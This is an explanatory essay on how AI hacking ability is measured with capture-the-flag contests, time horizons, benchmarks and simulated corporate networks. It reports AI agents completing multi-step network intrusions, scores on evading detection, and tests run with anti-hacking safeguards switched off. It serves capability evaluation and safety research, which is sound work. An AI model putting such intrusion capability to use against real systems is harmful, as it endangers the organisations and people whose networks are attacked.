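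Among teams that solved anything, the solve rate was 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of only 1.7. Hack The Box also found that the top 5% of AI teams, only six of 120, worked about four times as fast as their human counterparts. IT Brief, a technology news site, reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human ones. The effect of AI varies so much that evaluators can't correct a scoreboard for AI use by dividing by a fixed factor.

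The two groups in NeuroGrid also contained different people, who may have differed in skill. Hack The Box calls the AI teams "human-in-the-loop", but some humans did very little. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes coming fifth among the AI teams without solving any challenge by hand, only starting agents and encouraging them to continue when they stopped. In its account of its method, Hack The Box doesn't mention checking that the human-only teams avoided AI. If some of them used it, the advantage of AI was larger than Hack The Box reported.

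Hack The Box sells security training and assessment to companies, and it wrote the report for the executives who buy them. The report recommends, among other things, more training in both security and the use of AI. Hack The Box's *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn't Dead* (2026) also promotes CTFs as benchmarks for teams that use AI. The company's commercial interest is a reason to look at the report's other ratios as well as the headline one, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

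### Ways to get an unassisted baseline

The easiest solution is to use results from before AI could help much. Contests before November 2022 are the safest. Solve shares from 2023 to 2025 may be nearly as good for some contests, since picoCTF's solve rate on hard challenges barely moved until 2026, and Macaulay and colleagues report that players noticed a sudden change around January and February of that year. First solve times from the same period are riskier because each depends on a single team. However, models are more likely to have trained on solutions to older contests, which have been public for longer, and the supply of old contests is fixed.

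Organisers can instead supervise the players in person. The 2026 final of LakeCTF, at the Swiss university EPFL, allowed no language models. Macaulay and colleagues describe even stricter finals for the UK's national team, where players used locked-down laptops and couldn't copy and paste. One competitor still reached an AI feature through a search page. The main drawback of supervised finals is that few teams take part. EPFL (2026) reports that the LakeCTF final had ten. If five of ten teams solve a challenge, the 95% confidence interval for the share of teams that solve it runs from 24% to 76%. Finalists also have to qualify, usually online, where organisers can't watch them, so a supervised final may consist of teams that used AI to get there.

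Enforcing a ban online keeps the field large but takes a lot of work. The RITSEC organisers wrote a few challenges that would take a good human 20 to 30 minutes and an AI almost no time, then questioned teams that solved them suspiciously fast. They also asked teams to explain their solutions. Most disqualifications were for invented flags, which are plausible guesses that a model made up and a player submitted without checking. About twenty teams appealed, and the organisers reversed one decision. They didn't have time to check most of the field, so the solve shares still include an unknown number of AI solves. sylvie doubts that the same methods will keep working for long.

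A separate scoreboard for people who don't use AI relies more on honesty. KalmarCTF tried one in 2026, without prizes. In sylvie's view this was an advantage, because people had little reason to lie. Macaulay and colleagues consider it a weakness, because few people enter a division without prizes. Both have a point, and a prize large enough to attract strong teams would also attract cheats.

Organisers can also let everyone play together and ask them to declare their AI use. Krell proposes a "Solved with AI" switch that players set when they submit each flag. An evaluator could then recalculate first solve times and solve shares from the unassisted solves alone. But one dishonest answer can still make a first solve time wrong, and even an honest captain may answer incorrectly. Some RITSEC teams discovered during their appeals that a member had used AI and lied to teammates about it.

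Paying experts to work under observation gives the evaluator the most control. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested both the agents and the professionals on an organisation's live network. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, whereas commercial penetration tests usually last one to two weeks. There were also too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. CTF challenges are shorter, but ten experts spending three hours on each of 40 challenges would still need 1,200 hours, and the solve shares would be no more precise than those from the LakeCTF final.

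It takes less work to have experts attempt only a small sample of old challenges that already have first solve times from before 2022. If the experts consistently took about five times as long as the original winners, the evaluator could apply that factor to the rest of the set. The experts would need to be people who haven't read the writeups, and such people may be hard to find for well-known challenges.

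## How the difficulty of a challenge is measured

First solve time is one of several measures of difficulty. Organisers also publish difficulty labels and points, anyone with the scoreboard can calculate the share of participants who solved each challenge, and some platforms record when each player opened a challenge. These measures can differ so much that choosing a different one changes a result by as much as a year or two of AI progress.

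### Labels and points

Organisers often rate a challenge before any team has seen it, with a word such as "easy" or a fixed number of points. The rating is a prediction, and if the person making it also wrote the challenge, they can't easily tell where other people will get stuck. Zhang and colleagues call such points subjective and use first solve times for Cybench instead.

Difficulty labels can be informative within one organiser's challenges. On the Hack The Box machines released before ChatGPT, the median time to the first root solve rose with each difficulty level, from Easy to Insane. Labels are much less reliable for comparing challenges from different organisers. Zhang and colleagues judged Cell, which has the highest difficulty rating in NYU CTF Bench, to be about as hard as RPGO, a GlacierCTF challenge with a first solve time of 45 minutes. In Cybench, 21 of the 40 challenges have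 longer first solve times than RPGO.

A label can also describe who could solve the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) grades its short hacking tasks from "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, to "expert". In principle these labels mean the same thing whoever wrote the task, but someone still has to judge what a data analyst could do.

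Points that fall as more teams solve a challenge reflect what happened in the contest, but they give no information beyond the solve count. An evaluator who has the solve counts can therefore ignore them. Suppose every challenge starts at 500 points and loses one point per solve until it reaches 100. A challenge with 32 solves ends up worth 468 points, whether 60 or 4,000 teams took part. Challenges with 400 and 2,000 solves both end up worth 100, even though the second was clearly easier if both were in the same contest.

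### Solve share

The solve share depends on which teams entered and which challenges they tried. A team that never opened a challenge counts as a failure, just like a team that worked on it all weekend without solving it. If 32 of 368 active teams solve a challenge, the solve share is 9%, but if only 100 teams tried it, nearly a third of them succeeded. A challenge in an unpopular category, or one released near the end, can have a low solve share without being especially hard.

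A solve share also doesn't measure how long the work takes. Nearly everyone fails some challenges because they require an obscure idea, but a player who has the idea can finish in ten minutes. Other challenges need no special insight but take a full day of patient work.

Data on the share of teams that solved a challenge can also disappear. Reworr and colleagues give no figure for Triple Flavor, a challenge that GPT-5 solved at snakeCTF, because the contest's website shut down soon after the event.

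### How Cybench reconstructed first solve times

First solve times are at least in units that everyone understands. Few organisers publish them in a convenient form, though, so Zhang and colleagues had to work them out separately for each contest:

- Hack The Box's leaderboard showed when each team had solved each challenge. For the eight teams that solved everything, they copied these times by hand, subtracted the start time of the contest, and kept the shortest result for each challenge. They found no sign that the organisers had released challenges in stages.
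- At SekaiCTF, an automated message on the chat platform Discord announced the first solve of each challenge. The organisers released challenges in several waves, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted each challenge's own release time.
- GlacierCTF made similar announcements and confirmed that it had released everything at once, so they subtracted the start time of the contest.
- HKCert had no automatic record. For one challenge, Back to the Past, they used an announcement 32 minutes into the contest that ten teams had solved it. For the other, MOTP, an announcement came after 4 hours 52 minutes.

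HKCert also released its challenges in waves, without specifying which challenges were in each. The second wave came out four hours into the contest. Because HKCert labelled MOTP "easy", Zhang and colleagues assumed that it belonged to this wave and estimated its first solve time at 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the correct time is nearly six times as long.

This guess affected one of Cybench's original results. When the researchers broke challenges into steps and asked about each step in turn, GPT-4o solved MOTP, which had the longest first solve time of any challenge a model had solved. The next longest was 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues warn that MOTP is hard to compare with the others because it comes from a different competition.

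### What a first solve time leaves out

Even a perfectly recorded first solve time measures only the time that passed on the clock. If five teammates work on one challenge for an hour, they put in five hours of work but get a time of one hour. If one player solves four challenges in a row, spending half an hour on each, the last one gets a time of two hours. A team that starts six hours late adds six hours to all its times.

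Taking the fastest time of many teams removes most of the delay from late starts, because at least one team usually starts immediately. It works less well with the eight teams that Zhang and colleagues used for Hack The Box, especially for hard challenges, which all eight may have left until later. Very long times are the hardest to interpret. Robust CBC, a SekaiCTF challenge, had a first solve time of 24 hours 54 minutes. The first team to solve it may have worked on it for a full day, or may have slept or spent most of that day on other challenges.

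First solve times are also harder to interpret when challenges are related. In SekaiCTF, the first solve time was 35 minutes for a challenge called Noisy CRC and 1 hour 25 minutes for another called Noisier CRC. If both came out together and the same team solved them in that order, the second took at most 50 more minutes, and the team could reuse what it had learned from the first. An AI agent given only Noisier CRC doesn't have that advantage.

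Despite these errors, first solve times predicted fairly well what the models of 2024 could do. Without step-by-step questions, the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested solved, between them, eight of the 11 challenges with first solve times of up to 11 minutes and none of the 29 with longer times. One of the three short challenges they all failed was Urgent, which a human team had solved in four minutes. The times seem to put challenges in roughly the right order, but the experiment can't show whether the times themselves are accurate, because the results would look the same if every time were ten times longer.

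### Time from opening a challenge to submitting its flag

Petrov and Volkov explain that Hack The Box starts the clock only when a participant downloads a challenge's files or starts its server, and rates difficulty by the median time. Starting late or working on other challenges first therefore no longer affects the rating.

Some of the old problems remain. The measured time includes any time the player spends asleep, and a player who downloads every file in the first five minutes starts the timing for every challenge at once. On a team, one person may open a challenge and another may solve it.

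The median also includes only teams that succeeded, which can make a hard challenge look easier than a simple one. Suppose 3,000 teams solve a beginners' challenge, many of them slowly, with a median time of two hours. If only 40 expert teams solve a much harder challenge, and their median is 90 minutes, the harder challenge appears easier. To avoid this, an evaluator can use the same group of strong teams for every challenge, as Petrov and Volkov did with the top 1%, but even strong teams don't all solve the hardest challenges.

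*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of how novices learn from CTFs, shows how much solve times depend on who is timed. On the CorpoFeed challenge, beginners took an average of 3 hours, intermediate players 1.7 hours and experts 37 minutes. The groups were small and times varied widely within them, so the nearly fivefold gap between beginners and experts is only a rough estimate. Any of the three averages could reasonably be used as the "human time" for CorpoFeed.

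### One challenge, several difficulties

Empties, the challenge from the ASIS CTF qualifier, has unusually complete data. Reworr and colleagues measured the human teams' times from its release:

| Measure | Result for Empties |
|---|---|
| Solve share | 9% (32 of 368 active teams) |
| First solve time | 25 min |
| Median time among teams that solved it | 5 h 52 min |
| Mean time among teams that solved it | 8 h 6 min |
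| Time by which half of all active teams had solved it | never reached |

In a benchmark like Cybench, Empties would be a 25-minute challenge. An evaluator who used the median would put it at nearly six hours, 14 times as long.

Even the median solve time comes from an exceptional group. After 5 hours 52 minutes, only about 16 teams, or 4% of those active, had solved Empties. 336 active teams never solved it, so the typical active team has no solve time. An evaluator can at best record that these teams needed longer than the time they spent on the challenge, and nobody measured that time.

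The 14-fold gap probably exaggerates the difference in how long the teams worked. The fastest team must have started almost immediately, while the median team may have slept or solved other challenges first. If the median team worked on Empties for only two hours, the gap would be about fivefold.

GPT-5 solved Empties in 35 minutes, slower than the fastest human team but about ten times as fast as the median team. Readers would form very different impressions of GPT-5 if they saw only one of these comparisons, depending on which one it was.

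### From human times to a time horizon

Evaluators use these times to calculate a time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method for software tasks. The evaluator first gives every task a human time, then runs the model on all of them and records each success or failure. A logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%, describes how the chance of success drops as tasks get longer:

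P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, H is the time horizon, and a is the steepness of the curve. Fitting the curve to the recorded successes and failures gives the values of H and a. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is exactly one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of t changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from 5 to 10 minutes or from 5 to 10 hours.

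For example, suppose an agent solves 90% of 15-minute challenges, 50% of two-hour challenges and 10% of 16-hour challenges. Its time horizon is two hours, and a is about 0.73. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. This agent would solve 80% of challenges that take people about 32 minutes, so its 80% horizon is roughly a quarter of its 50% horizon.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take two hours for someone with little background on the job, such as a new hire or an outside contractor. It doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours or can replace a professional for that long. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a horizon for software can't be used as one for hacking.

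### Estimates for hacking since 2025

In July 2025, the software engineer Sean Peters published an early estimate of how long a hacking task AI models can complete, in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. Peters combined five sets of tasks, from terminal commands that take an expert a second or so to the hardest challenges in Cybench. The best models of the time had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, meaning they had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert that long. Horizons had been doubling roughly every five months.

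The human times were the weakest part of Peters's study. Peters had hoped to collect submission times from the websites of old contests, but most of the pages were missing or inaccessible, and the researchers behind the CTF benchmarks didn't reply. Cybench was the only one of the five sets with times from real competitors. For InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench, Peters estimated the times with help from an AI model, using Cybench challenges as reference points, so any error in Cybench's first solve times could carry over to those estimates. Another weakness was that each model had only one attempt at each task.

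Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, planned a better study with Jack Payne. They wanted to run each model three to five times, add tasks based on real software flaws, and pay a security expert for time estimates, which they would check against first solve times where these existed. Peters reports in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, a page about the grant that funded this work, that the work led to the creation of Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia.

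Lyptus published a study in 2026 that used 291 tasks and ten professional security practitioners. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024.

The increase from six minutes to three hours is 30-fold, but the two groups of models came out less than a year apart. At Lyptus's trend of one doubling every 5.7 months, the horizon would grow only about 2.6-fold in eight months. Unless progress was much faster than that, most of the increase came from changes in how the researchers measured the horizon, including different tasks, new human times and more generous limits on the models.

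Those limits greatly affect the result. The three-hour figure comes from tests in which each model could use two million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the recent rate of progress Lyptus reports, the same gain would take about ten months.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, gives newer figures based on the 80% horizon and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. By February, AISI estimated that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024; three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

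AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and few people had attempted them under timed conditions. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. A logistic curve can't give a reliable horizon for such a model, because its success rate never falls to 80% in the data. With no token limit, AISI could not calculate horizons.

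### How first solve times bias a time horizon

If every first solve time were one tenth of the time an ordinary expert needs, each model's measured horizon would also be one tenth of its proper value. The doubling time would be unaffected because every horizon would be too short by the same factor, so an evaluator could still rely on the trend.

The six-minute horizon was about a tenth of METR's figure for software at the time, and Peters suggested that the speed of elite CTF teams could explain much of the gap. The professional developers METR timed weren't racing anyone. CTF players also practise for speed, recognise common tricks and keep code from earlier contests, so a security professional who doesn't compete could take much longer on the same challenge.

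The trend becomes unreliable when only the long tasks have first solve times. Suppose a model's true horizon grows in 30 months from 5 minutes to 5 hours 52 minutes, the median time for Empties. It has doubled about six times, or once every five months. If the short tasks have ordinary expert times but the long ones have first solve times, the horizon appears to grow only from 5 minutes to 25, and the doubling time appears to be 13 months. Benchmarks that combine short tasks with CTF challenges can have this error, since the longest tasks tend to come from the contests.

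Random errors in the human times flatten the fitted curve, because some challenges recorded as short are really long and others recorded as long are really short, which weakens the relationship between recorded time and success. The flattening may barely move the 50% point, but it shifts the other points. If errors reduced the steepness in the earlier example from 0.73 to 0.5, the agent's 80% horizon would fall from 32 minutes to 18, even if the agent itself had not changed.

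Late starts and work on other challenges push first solve times up, so the errors partly cancel, but probably not completely. For Empties, the median team took five times as long as the fastest, even assuming it worked for only two hours, and in most contests some good team tries each challenge early. A horizon calculated from first solve times is therefore likely to understate what a model can do compared with an ordinary professional. It is more accurately described as the time the fastest teams need.

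### Estimating human times from AI results

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how long tasks take humans without collecting new human times. They fit a logistic curve like the one above to records of which models solved which tasks, but estimate each task's difficulty from those results. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty score. When they compare these scores with human times for METR's tasks, each extra point of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. They can use this conversion to predict a human time for any task that enough models have tried.

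The scores explain 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human times on METR's tasks. This relationship is strong, but predictions for single tasks can still be far off. If human times typically differ from their average by a factor of ten, predictions will typically be off by a factor of 2.7.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to Cybench and report that its predictions agree well with the available human times. They left out challenges that no model had solved, because their difficulty scores would be unreliable. The method is therefore least useful for the hardest challenges, where human times are also the most difficult to obtain.

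A more basic problem is that AI and people find different things hard, as AISI notes about its own tasks. If models are unusually good at cryptography, the method will predict that cryptography challenges are quick for people too. The agreement with Cybench doesn't rule this out. Liu and colleagues calibrated their scale on people working at an ordinary pace, while Cybench's times come from the first to solve each challenge in a competition. If the predictions match those times in length as well as in order, one explanation is that models are better at CTF challenges than at software tasks that take people just as long, but only timing more people could confirm this.

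## Choosing a range of difficulty and replacing it when models solve everything

A challenge helps to compare two models only if one is more likely to solve it than the other. If every model solves a challenge, or none does, removing it wouldn't change the ranking. Evaluators therefore want challenges close to the level of the models they are testing. They also want to keep using the same set for years as models improve, so they usually include challenges from several difficulty bands, which are groups of challenges treated as similarly hard.

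### Why success rates near 50% are the most informative

Suppose a model's chance of solving a challenge, p, follows the logistic curve used for time horizons. Statisticians measure how much one attempt reveals about the model's ability with a quantity called Fisher information, which for this curve is

a²p(1 − p)

where a is the steepness of the curve. The value is highest when p is 50%, because p(1 − p) is then 0.25. At 95% or 5% it is only 0.0475, so the evaluator needs about five times as many challenges for the same precision. At 99% it takes about 25 times as many, because failures are so rare.

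Even at 50%, a typical benchmark score is imprecise. By the same formula as for solve shares, a score of 50% on 40 challenges has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65%. If the challenges are split into four bands of ten, a score of 50% within one band has a standard error of about 16 points.

Running each challenge many times doesn't remove this error. A model that always solves the same 20 of 40 challenges and never the rest will score 50% every time, but it might have scored 42% or 58% on 40 different challenges from the same contests. Comparing two models on the same challenges is usually more precise, because an unusually easy selection helps both.

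Zhang and colleagues spread the first solve times of Cybench's 40 challenges roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. That range is 9.5 doublings, with about four challenges in each. If all 40 were at the level of today's best model, they would lose their value as models improved. The table compares the typical error in a time horizon for a spread like Cybench's and for 40 challenges that all take 55 minutes, the middle of the range on the logarithmic scale. It assumes correct human times, one attempt per challenge and the steepness of 0.73 from the earlier example.

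| Benchmark | Error for a model with a 55-minute horizon | Error for a model with a 25-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 40 challenges spread from 2 minutes to 25 hours | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.8 |
| 40 challenges of 55 minutes each | factor of 1.4 | factor of 2.4 |

The even spread costs a little precision at first and gives a much better estimate once models have improved.

### How evaluators define the bands

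OpenAI and AISI were both sorting competitions into high-school, university and professional tiers by 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI calls the middle tier "collegiate". These tiers are easy to apply because the evaluator only needs to know which contest a challenge came from.

The tiers overlap a great deal, though. Cybench is a professional-level benchmark, yet 11 of its 40 challenges had first solve times of 11 minutes or less. At picoCTF, a high-school contest, the median first solve time for hard challenges ranged from 40 to 340 minutes in the years before 2026. The players were different, so the times aren't directly comparable, but a professional label doesn't guarantee a hard challenge. Difficulty also varies within a contest aimed at one audience. The picoCTF challenges in InterCode-CTF took its authors an average of 3.5 minutes.

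OpenAI later narrowed its reporting to professional-level challenges in the CTF section of its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2-Codex. Leaving out the easy tiers saves money and loses little information when the aim is to compare the newest models. But Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that benchmarks with very high scores are still useful for checking whether a new model has lost a skill and for comparing smaller models.

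AISI currently sorts tasks by who could do them, into technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert levels. It says apprentice tasks typically need less than a year of experience and expert tasks more than ten. For its April 2026 charts, AISI gave models different token limits depending on the level, up to 2.5 million per attempt on the two lower levels and up to 50 million on the two upper ones.

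Ranking challenges by the years of experience they require also gives a different order from ranking them by the hours of work they take. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview never failed any of AISI's six longest tasks but failed more than a quarter of the expert-level ones. An evaluator who selected challenges only by length could therefore leave out many of those that are hardest for models.

### Cybench from 2024 to 2026

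When Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on Cybench in 2024, the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 challenges without step-by-step questions. GPT-4o solved five, and the weakest model solved two. Every model failed the same 32 challenges, so the differences between them came entirely from the other eight, which all had first solve times of 11 minutes or less.

The ranking was fragile because there were so few useful challenges. When the researchers gave the top two models three attempts each, GPT-4o also solved seven. The hardest challenges were far too difficult for the models. Robust CBC had a first solve time of nearly 25 hours and required several insights about cryptography. Every model failed it, even after a hint about the kind of attack to use.

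By April 2026 Cybench had become too easy for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it solved all 35 of the challenges it attempted, in all ten tries at each. Anthropic had left out the other five challenges for infrastructure reasons. The company judged that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities" and was considering whether to stop reporting any CTF results.

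A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. A model that solves all 35 challenges in a benchmark could still fail up to 8% of similar ones, at 95% confidence, or it could be able to solve much harder ones. Errors in the benchmark also matter more when scores are near the top. Anthropic found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong, so its new Cybench figures may differ from those it published before. Grading errors of two percentage points hardly matter for a model that scores 17%, but they could account for all the failures of a model that scores 98%.

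Models solved Cybench's challenges sooner than the trend in time horizons would suggest. Robust CBC took human teams 136 times as long to solve as the hardest challenges that models solved in 2024, a difference of 7.1 doublings. Unless Robust CBC was among the five challenges that Anthropic left out, models progressed from those challenges to solving it in 20 months, or one doubling every 2.8 months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months.

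Several things could explain the difference. Mythos Preview was well above AISI's trend. The agents of 2024 had at most 15 turns per challenge and kept only the last three in memory, so they might have solved more with better software. The first team to solve Robust CBC may have slept for much of those 25 hours. Published solutions may also have helped the later models. The date when a benchmark reaches 100% is therefore a poor measure of how fast AI is improving.

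Some companies had given up on public benchmarks before then. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater of the security firm Armadin recalls that the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 the team considered such tests "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it benefits from a reputation for beating benchmarks, but Anthropic's results support the same conclusion.

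### The UK institute's expert level

The AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks stayed difficult for longer. No model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, it published a new comparison. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average success rates on expert-level tasks:

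| Model | Expert-level success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were effectively tied, and both were probably better than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had "edged out" Mythos Preview, but the lead is only 2.8 points, less than the 4.4 points between the two published scores for Mythos Preview. The institute has 95 tasks across all four levels. Even if all of them were expert-level, a score of 70% would have a standard error of 4.7 points, and with fewer tasks the error would be larger.

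At around 70%, the expert level was close to its most informative range. It may not stay there much longer, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several stronger models.

### What harder competitions could add

An evaluator whose models solve every challenge could look for harder contests. In April 2025, the challenges from PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifying round would have made a good hardest tier, since Claude could solve none of them. But by early 2026, AI could solve all but one of the "pwn" challenges in the DiceCTF qualifying round, so much harder contests were already becoming scarce.

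The length of a contest limits how hard its challenges can usefully be, because a challenge that no team finishes has no first solve time. Most contests last a few days at most, and Cybench already contains a challenge that took almost 25 hours. A challenge first solved at the end of a 48-hour contest would extend the range by less than one doubling, or about four and a half months of progress at AISI's estimated rate. Elite teams do more in 48 hours than ordinary ones, so the gain could be somewhat larger.

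The hardest contests also provide the least human data. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF solved nothing, which leaves few solves for estimating how hard each challenge was.

A more basic limitation is that even expert-level challenges "only test specific skills in isolation", as the AI Security Institute puts it. Someone attacking a company has to find a way in, steal passwords, move between computers and reach the valuable data, and a failure at any stage can end the attack. Agents with similar scores on separate challenges could therefore differ widely on a full attack. If an attack has 32 steps, an agent with a 95% chance of succeeding at each step completes all of them only 19% of the time (0.95^32), while an agent with a 99% chance does so 72% of the time.

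Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the calculation exaggerates the difference. But results for OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. On Irregular's long scenarios, GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. On its short Atomic Challenges, Astra scored 100% to Sol's 94% on attacking simulated networks, and 100% to Sol's 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Standard jeopardy contests have no category for evasion, so even a harder one would not reveal that weakness.

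### Simulated networks

Evaluators have responded by building cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

Counting the steps a model completes gives partial credit, so a range is useful long before any model can finish it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

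The steps, however, vary in how long they take. The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours needed for the whole range. AISI's post on Mythos Preview gives 20 hours for the same range. Both totals are estimates because the range is a private simulation, with no field of human teams to supply times.

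In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. AISI reported in May that a newer version had finished it in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show how much the newer version had improved at The Last Ones, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. The Cooling Tower result also needs care, because the earlier version had failed there on ordinary office systems, before it reached the industrial equipment that the range was supposed to test.

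These networks were easy targets in some respects, because they had no defenders and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

Two models have already solved it, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

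| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. This makes it harder to judge how secure a network they could have broken into unaided.

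Success rates on Zero Energy jumped from zero to 100%, as one would expect from a test with only one level of difficulty. The result shows that GPT-6 Astra passed a threshold that GPT-5.6 Sol had not, but not how far past it. The two successful models still differ in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra finishing in about a third of the time. Evaluators could also use time and cost to compare models on old CTF challenges that every model now solves.

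### Real software and devices

Evaluators can also raise the difficulty by testing models on software that people use. Anthropic now considers CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in open-source projects, more reflective of a model's ability than CTF challenges. Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of the flaws from a general description, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With so many tasks, each score has a standard error of only about one point, so Mythos Preview's 16-point lead over Opus 4.6 is clear, but the two-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance.

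A test with many attempts may still cover few distinct tasks. Anthropic also gave models 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox browser and five attempts at turning each group into a working attack, for a total of 250 attempts. Almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever group it started from, so the 250 results depend heavily on those bugs. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, but Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly improved.

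FrontierCyber, Irregular's newer benchmark, uses current phones, databases and other real systems with most of their normal defences. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model has a fixed starting point and goal, such as getting from a phone's browser to its contacts. As in a CTF, a hidden flag proves success.

Because the challenges don't prescribe a route to the solution, nobody knows their difficulty in advance. Irregular predicts it from features such as how closely experts have already examined the software, how strong its defences are and how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine. It sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands, then checks the predictions against models' results.

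This approach loses two advantages of competition challenges. First, a CTF challenge that a team has solved is certainly solvable, but a phone may contain no flaw that gives an attacker the contacts, so a model's failure is hard to interpret. Irregular reduces this problem by recording partial progress. For example, it might install an app with a unique name on the phone. If a model with access only to the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably got past a barrier. Second, Irregular warns that one model's result from June can't be compared with another's from September, even on the same version of the benchmark, because companies fix flaws and researchers publish new ones. Evaluators who want to follow progress over several years would have to keep rerunning old models.

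Tests based on real software can also become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt version left room for higher scores. The score may have dropped because the model could not have learned as much about the recent flaws in training, because those flaws were harder, or both.

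### How far competition scores predict real attacks

A high CTF score is better evidence of some abilities than of others, because models that do equally well on short tasks can differ on long ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from June 2026, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but on the cyber ranges it only matched the older Opus 4.5. AISI concludes that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, so the estimate varies by three months depending on the test used.

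High scores don't necessarily lead to more attacks, either. The research group Epoch AI describes an argument that the dangers of Mythos Preview are exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched it on many cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. This is weak evidence about what the models can do, since safeguards may block dangerous requests and criminals may be slow to adopt new tools. It is a better argument against using benchmark scores to forecast damage.

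Criminals may not need the skills that hard challenges test. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most CTF challenges, because attackers want easy money and years-old flaws still work. If so, a model that can solve only medium-difficulty challenges may already be useful to many criminals. Harder competitions would reveal more about attacks on well-defended targets, where the evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, but Irregular found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different systems, so their results may not conflict.

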